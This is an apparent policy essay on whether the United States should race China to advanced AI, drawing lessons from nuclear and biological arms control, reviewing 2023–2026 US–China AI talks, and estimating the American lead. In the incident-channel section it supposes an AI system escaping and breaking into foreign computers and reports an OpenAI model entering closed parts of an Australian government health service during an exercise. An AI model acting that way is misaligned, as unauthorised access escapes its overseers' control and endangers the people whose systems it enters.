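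Inspection would have been difficult even if both governments had been more willing. To be sure that no secret bomb programme existed, American inspectors would have needed to travel all over the Soviet Union, and in doing so they would have identified targets for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. They think clearer policymaking would not have saved the talks, which would have needed something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength between the two countries to succeed.

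*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a RAND paper by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, puts more weight on the terms of an agreement. Hatz (2025) summarises the RAND paper's argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will also see an AI proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

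If Stalin would have refused any offer, a fairer one would only have made his refusal clearer, but if the terms mattered, the United States should have improved them. What historians know about Stalin suggests he would have refused anyway, but nobody tested this, because the United States never made an offer that put its own bombs at risk early on. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the Soviet evidence is thin and that this is a single case. We can therefore learn little from the Baruch Plan about how a rival would respond to a more balanced proposal. It would be quite normal for a Chinese government to reject an American plan to inspect China first.

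Later nuclear diplomacy also gives reason to doubt that negotiating from a position of strength leads to agreement. The two superpowers agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, but by then each could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think that this shared vulnerability made the treaty possible, and that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. If they are right, a widening lead postpones agreement. However, both superpowers also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and it is easier for countries to limit others than to limit themselves.

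The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope so that the fuel would still produce power but would not explode. This was supposed to separate peaceful uses from military ones. Other scientists called it impractical as soon as the report came out, and they were right. Designers of AI agreements could easily repeat this mistake by making a treaty depend on an untested way of telling safe AI training from dangerous training.

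### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force to keep the bomb out of Soviet hands. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its nuclear sites. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, argued that America should threaten war. One listener remembered him saying that America should strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb, because a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse.

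This is the most violent version of the argument for a national AI project. Truman did not act on it, and Zaidi and Dafoe give mostly practical reasons why.

The United States had very few bombs. A war plan of January 1946 assumed there were 196, but there were only about seven. There were 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Secrecy was so tight that Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how small the stockpile was. The air force did not know where the Soviet atomic sites were and had trouble choosing any targets. A strike would probably have led to general war, in which the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe for at least a year and millions would have died. The American public also wanted its soldiers home.

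Moral objections and the belief that alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion also played a part, as did complacency. One set of war plans assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners, though Bush and Conant, who knew the science well, had predicted the timing almost exactly.

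The United States was overconfident that it would stay ahead of the Soviet Union, which made it less interested in a deal but also made a preventive war less likely. Zaidi and Dafoe think good intelligence about Soviet progress might have triggered such a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that a race can become more dangerous when both sides know how close it is.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, but it gained no safety regime and surprisingly little influence from it. Secretary of State James Byrnes began as a hawk but came to support international control, partly because the bomb was not helping in negotiations with Moscow. After the monopoly ended, the United States developed the much more powerful hydrogen bomb and tested it in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

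Supporters of a national AI project can fairly answer that superintelligence would be a greater advantage than 13 bombs and some uncertain target maps. Copies of a finished AI could run in many data centres at once, and if the system were as capable as Aschenbrenner expects, it could help to find the targets. The rival's position might also be weaker. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually. So although a single Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly, the United States might keep its lead in AI even if China built a system as good as last year's American one.

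Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, so nuclear rivals can eventually stop building. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. A leader in AI might keep its advantage for longer than a nuclear leader could, yet never feel safe enough to stop.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union openly refused the Baruch Plan, but it signed the ban on biological weapons and then broke it on an enormous scale.

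On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. The United States had little to lose, because germs were slow and unpredictable weapons, nuclear forces already deterred an attack, and poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon's decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

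The Soviet government was one of the convention's three official sponsors. Within about two years of signing, it created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but developed weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

The United States suspected that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons but could not prove it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The Soviet Union had been cheating for about 17 years by the time Western governments learned the real scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.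 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

Besides wanting an advantage, Soviet leaders may have cheated because they thought the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled that Soviet specialists never believed Nixon had ended the American programme and assumed it had continued in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that American intelligence had strengthened this suspicion by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. Inspections in both countries might have corrected the Soviet belief and given the United States a chance to discover Biopreparat.

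The cheating did surprisingly little military harm to the United States, which still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up superintelligence while its rival secretly built it might have no such deterrent, depending on whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. If Fearon is right that it would, the country could withstand being cheated for a while. If Aschenbrenner is right that it would not, a treaty as weak as the 1972 convention could be fatal to the country that complied.

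Advanced AI is harder to hide than anthrax, because a biological weapons laboratory can look exactly like a vaccine factory. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that international controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that outsiders can monitor. If dangerous AI became cheap and widely accessible, Vermeer thinks the governance of genetic engineering would be a better model. Better algorithms make AI cheaper and more accessible, so an agreement might become harder to verify the longer governments wait.

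### Steps that did not depend on the rival's consent

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent detonation without a code. It then shared information about them with the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a precedent for sharing AI safety research. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks whether or not Moscow did anything in return.

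The locks were unusually easy to share because the basic idea could be explained without revealing how an American warhead worked, and a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on later American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, some of which failed. The more complex the technology, the more closely engineers had to work together, and the more each side worried about exposing its secrets. AI safety methods will often be complex, and some also make a model more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns of this danger and notes that experts who already knew each other made the later cooperation possible.

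The reciprocal cuts of 1991 were much larger. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases around the world and from its ships, and would take its bombers off alert. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Together, the two countries took thousands of weapons out of service. By comparison, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two presidents had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate.

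The two sides could move quickly because neither insisted on verification. The lack of verification was also the arrangement's weakness, and American officials later doubted whether Russia had kept all its promises. But Bush had chosen cuts that were safe even if Moscow ignored them. The Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe, so short-range nuclear weapons had lost most of their purpose. After the failed coup of August 1991, the Americans feared Soviet warheads falling into the wrong hands more than they feared a Soviet attack.

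Nixon and Bush both began by giving up weapons that the United States hardly needed. A government that believes superintelligence is the most valuable weapon in history will find it harder to go first, although it may find smaller things to offer. Gorbachev was also a willing partner leading a collapsing state, a description that does not fit China's leadership well today.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

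Israel and the United States gained time by using force or sabotage against weaker states, but in Iraq this also made the government more determined to get a bomb.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid succeeded in the narrow sense that Iraq never replaced the reactor, but it may not have made an Iraqi bomb less likely. French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching Osirak, making it hard to produce plutonium there in secret. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a hidden programme to enrich uranium instead, partly with a method that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge.

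The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. It pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also set off a determined secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The bombing campaign of the 1991 Gulf War missed much of the programme because its location was unknown, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq had lost the war. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That can't be ruled out, but Iraq would have had to get the plutonium past inspectors.

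The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, did its main damage in late 2009 and early 2010. It wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of them. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly thought this had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the effect was much smaller, because inspectors' reports showed Iran's total output of enriched uranium still rising during 2010.

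Iran was already building its fortified plant inside a mountain at Fordow before Stuxnet struck, probably to protect it from Israeli bombs, so the worm did not drive the programme underground as the Osirak raid had driven Iraq's. Iran kept enriching uranium, installed thousands more centrifuges and accepted limits only in the nuclear agreement of 2015, which the United States left three years later. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed both Natanz and Fordow. If Stuxnet was useful, it was because it gave diplomats more time, and the agreement they reached limited enrichment far more than the sabotage had.

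A two-year delay is short for a nuclear programme that lasts decades, but it could erase a whole lead in AI, so an attacker might accept results as modest as Stuxnet's. It would also have to risk the same outcome as the Osirak strike, because a rival that had been developing AI openly, mostly for profit, could decide that it needed a secret military programme.

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer precedent for a confrontation with China comes from 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. They sounded out Moscow about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike by the United States alone, preferring to let the Chinese test go ahead. China exploded its first bomb the following month. Although the United States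 was far stronger than China, it judged a Chinese bomb less dangerous than the war that might have prevented it.

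## Whether China is refusing to cooperate

The case for going ahead alone assumes that China will not accept limits on AI, or will not keep them. Published accounts of US–China talks up to early December 2026 cannot confirm this, because they include no American proposal for a verified limit on advanced AI that China could have rejected, and no such Chinese proposal either. The two governments have exchanged complaints and general principles, and made a few modest promises in the autumn of 2026.

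### Talks and proposals up to 2025

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. China called for human control of AI, testing based on each system's risk, and a governing body under the United Nations. It opposed exclusive groups of countries that hold back other countries' AI. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

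American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. No second round followed. That November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States refused to sign. In July China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan, whose first line declares a race for "global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference that week complained that the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety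 rules.

China has been more willing than the United States to sign general statements, but none of them would have slowed a Chinese company or let foreigners into a Chinese data centre. China also has more support at the UN than it would have in any group the United States organised. A government that only wanted to look responsible could have made the same proposals.

### The agreements of 2026

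*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. They may be right, but Chinese officials then also have reason to be careful about what they disclose.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry then confirmed that the countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Running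 the AI talks through trade officials made them quick to arrange, but it also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the main agreement. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its term for all AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). So the American name does not mean that the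 two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

Neither leader presented the agreement as a limit on competition. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, but the Associated Press reported "no major breakthroughs" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026).

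Some people close to the Chinese side wanted more. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The account suggested starting with shared definitions of "major risk" and serious loss of control, then setting rules on which incidents a country must report, how soon and in what detail, and what should happen if it fails to report one. This is the closest thing in the public record to a Chinese request for enforceable terms. It is not an official position, but state-linked media rarely float ideas that the government dislikes.

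On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

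On 16 November, at the start of the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

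Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

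It is unclear whether the two governments held the dialogue in November as planned. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, they had announced no separate date for it, and neither Xinhua in its account nor Bessent in his interview mentioned a session. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met quietly. If officials did not meet at all, both countries missed the only deadline in the agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

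### What the promises require

None of these commitments is a treaty, none carries a penalty, and none limits how powerful a model either country may build.

| Promise | What it requires | Whether the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions (November 2024) | A person controls the decision to use nuclear weapons | No agreed method |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Officials exchange views, with a further round in November | Yes, since both sides attend |
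| Incident channel (September 2026) | The governments set up a line of communication | Each side can see that the line exists, but not which incidents the other keeps quiet |
| Military decisions (November 2026, as Bessent describes it) | People take part in decisions on major military operations | No published method |

The military promise is especially vague. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is much narrower. An officer who approved a computer's list of targets after looking at it for ten seconds might satisfy either version. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work. Another country can hardly hold China to a promise that only an American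 official has described, although China's silence about it does not prove that Xi disagreed, since governments choose what to publish.

The incident channel could do more good. If an American AI system escaped and broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent a dangerous response. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries still share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond.

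An incident in June 2026 shows why the criteria matter. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. One official might call this a serious loss of control because the model entered a government's computers without permission, while another might call it a minor security fault at a company. Unless the governments agree in advance on how to classify such cases, each can leave out whatever embarrasses it without clearly breaking its word.

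### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Evidence about China's ambitions does not settle whether it would cooperate, though it helps show how urgent the problem is. A country racing towards superintelligence might be doing so only because it fears losing, and so could accept a limit that bound everyone. Even a country with no interest in superintelligence could refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

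Those who think China is racing can point to official statements. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". When the U.S.-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards AGI.

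Chinese executives are more direct about their goals. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

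Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at Cambridge, describes the story of a race to a decisive advantage as a "dangerous fiction". The Transformer article, based on a paper he wrote with the article's author and two others, argues that the idea is mainly American and that technology companies have used it to win contracts and resist regulation. In 2017, for instance, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning had been a sales pitch.

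Some of the article's evidence about China comes from official documents. The AI+ Initiative of 2025, the most comprehensive statement of China's national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its targets are for adoption, such as getting AI devices and agents into 70% of their intended uses by 2027. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which spread through an economy over decades and gave no country an instant victory. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a promise to explore it may mean less than the English translation suggests.

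Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a general system must be able to act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that putting all their resources into computing power would make little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less money than their American competitors.

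The Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the American scale would need. This is perhaps the most useful evidence, and it is harder to fake than a policy document. However, it shows only that Beijing has no national project. Washington does not have one either, yet American companies are plainly racing. Chinese companies could also race without a state order, while their government concentrated on putting AI into factories.

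If China emphasises adoption because it lacks chips, as Ng suggests, its priorities could change when its own factories catch up. The documents are good evidence that China's leaders have not organised policy around superintelligence so far, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they believed the United States was about to build it.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo makes a related criticism of American policy in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He traces the 2022 chip controls to AI safety researchers' idea of controlling computing power so that nobody could misuse dangerous AI. But American officials applied the idea almost entirely to China, which made Chinese cooperation on safety less likely. Triolo thinks that no worldwide safeguards can work without China, and that fear of the other side gaining a decisive advantage could lead either country to attack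 data centres, or China to move against Taiwan.

Later events support only part of Triolo's 2025 argument. He expected American policy to keep blocking progress on an international safety regime, but in 2026 the two governments opened a dialogue even as the United States was tightening its controls. They have still agreed to nothing binding, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was unresolved after Shenzhen. Triolo also writes that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection with its military, but an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. Outsiders cannot easily determine who is right, and either way, an army can find uses for a model built for civilians.

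Both critics worry that talk of a race will start one. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing know the American theory of decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies. If so, an American national project could lead them to do so.

### American resistance to binding rules

Chinese officials could find plenty of evidence that the United States is refusing to cooperate. On 19 November, the day he met Xi, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In September he had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Bessent, who leads the talks with China, wrote in the spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard.

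The governments also disagree about where to make AI rules. After the September summit, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In February, the White House had rejected global governance of AI. China can therefore present the United States as the country refusing to cooperate, while American officials can reply that China prefers large forums because they decide nothing.

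The American refusal is only partial. The United States proposed the incident channel and offered to exchange testing methods, which goes further than anything in China's official summary. Trump objects to regulation that might slow American companies. He might be more willing to accept a limit that slowed Chinese companies equally, but he has not said so. A government that resists binding rules at home will also struggle to persuade a rival that it would obey international ones.

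### Telling refusal from distrust

China's willingness to join the dialogue is very little evidence of its intentions, because joining requires so little of it. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to be stalling or to sincerely want limits but fear American cheating. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that a stalling government would join 90% of the time and a sincere one 95% of the time. China's agreement to join should then raise the official's confidence in its sincerity from 50% to only 51%.

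A more demanding offer would be more informative. The United States could propose that both countries meter the power used by their largest data centres, without revealing anything about the models inside. If a sincere government would accept this 60% of the time and a stalling one 10% of the time, acceptance would raise the official's confidence that China is sincere from 50% to 86%. A rejection would lower it to 31%, which is far from proof that China would reject every offer.

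China's stated reasons for a rejection would also matter, because better verification can address only some kinds of distrust. If Chinese officials feared that the United States would secretly train AI models, meters and inspectors might reassure them. If they feared that a later president would abandon the agreement, as the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, inspections could not help, and they would need terms that left China no worse off after an American withdrawal. If they objected that a freeze would keep China permanently in second place, the dispute would be about what China got in return for accepting it.

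Once the two governments have agreed on what to report, the incident channel offers another test. Disclosing an embarrassing failure that the other country would never have discovered is a real sacrifice for the arrangement, unlike reporting what newspapers have already published. Washington could also propose consequences for failing to report, as Yuyuan Tantian suggested. If Beijing then lost interest, that would be evidence of stalling, but if Washington would not accept such a rule for its own companies, the United States would be the obstacle.

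China would appear settled on refusing if it turned down several balanced offers, changed its objections whenever the United States met them, and did not respond when the United States eased its own restrictions. Nobody has observed this pattern, because nobody has made the offers. To make the first one, the United States would have to be ready to put the same meters on American data centres, and nothing in Bessent's published remarks suggests that it is.

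## How large the American lead is and whether it can be held

A country that plans to go ahead alone needs a lead that lasts long enough to be useful. Estimates of the American lead over China in late 2026 range from about three to nine months, mostly because people measure different things.

The quality of released models is the easiest part of the American lead to measure. A lead also includes the chips that train and run those models, the algorithms that determine how much a developer gets from each chip, the researchers, and the systems that laboratories have built but not released. A country can be ahead on one of these and level on another. Chinese engineers who were good at copying might match American models for a while with far fewer chips, but China would still be far behind if the contest depended on who could run more copies of its models.

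### The gap between released models

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. The leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between the two types is a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored as high 93 days earlier.

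That number depends heavily on the date. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Moonshot had started selling access to the model 11 days earlier, so the lag at launch was about 53 days. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on a related index on launch day, by 58 to 55. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about two weeks later, and the gap widened again.

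The lag also differs from the time China would need to catch up. On Raschka's index, Fable 5.2 scores 368 and K3.1 Pro scores 337. American developers gained those 31 points in about ten weeks, but a Chinese company improving at half their speed would need about twenty.

Several organisations have found longer gaps, especially in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's measurements since 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests Chinese models as they appear, and Britain's AI Security Institute published its own comparison, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

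| Tester | Date | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
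| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise on them, so a follower may look closer than it is. On old tests, both models may score near the maximum, which makes even a large difference in ability look small. SemiAnalysis limits this problem by comparing open and closed models era by era, each time against the best result of the period.

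The October cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and concerns GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), used a different method and found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

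The evidence is less clear on whether China is further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI found the opposite for an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, which matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Companies may also limit their models' cybersecurity abilities on purpose. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. Its low cybersecurity scores would then be weak evidence of what Moonshot could build for the Chinese government.

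Well-informed observers disagree about the overall size of the American lead. In July 2026 the newsletter Interconnects estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had cut a gap of six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In November the writer Dan Wang still put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

### What laboratories keep private

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, as Raschka acknowledges, and those would matter most in a race. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that GLM-5.3 later resembled. In September OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns.

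The real lead equals the public gap plus the time American laboratories hold back their best models, minus the time Chinese laboratories hold back theirs. If the public gap is three months, and American companies wait four months before release while Chinese ones wait one, the real lead is six months. Longer safety testing in America would therefore shrink the public gap even if the real lead stayed the same.

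Nobody outside the companies knows how long American and Chinese developers each wait between building a model and releasing it. Chinese developers released no flagship model between late July and late October 2026, only fast, cheap versions. They might have been stuck or working on something better. A national project would make this uncertainty worse by keeping its best models secret, and Beijing would probably respond by hiding its own.

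### Chips, ideas and people

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

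In Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite photographs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated from the size and number of the cooling units that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

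The buildings already running at Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Even if Horinger's true figure is at the top of that range, Colossus 2 has about eight times as much.

More chips speed up research, but less than proportionally, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the chips gives twice the speed. The number of AI workers a country can run is closer to proportional to its chips, so even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China.

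China has an advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says that the country's enormous construction of power plants could help narrow the gap. Cheap power lets a company use less efficient chips, but it does not help much if the company has too few of them.

Wang points out that American laboratories also attract many Chinese researchers with their pay, colleagues and computing power. A national project with strict security clearances might have to exclude some of them, and if they went home, their work would benefit China instead of the United States.

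### How export controls work and how developers get round them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. The controls work slowly because chips already in China keep running. But over time, a developer that cannot get more chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, which leaves it less money for the next model.

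The equipment controls may matter more in the long run. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but probably not catch up, because export controls limit the most important ways it could expand.

If the United States has seven to nine times as much computing power as China, a lead of three to seven months in released models looks surprisingly short. Chinese companies have good engineers, but they have also had help from American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, identifies three sources of this help: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models.

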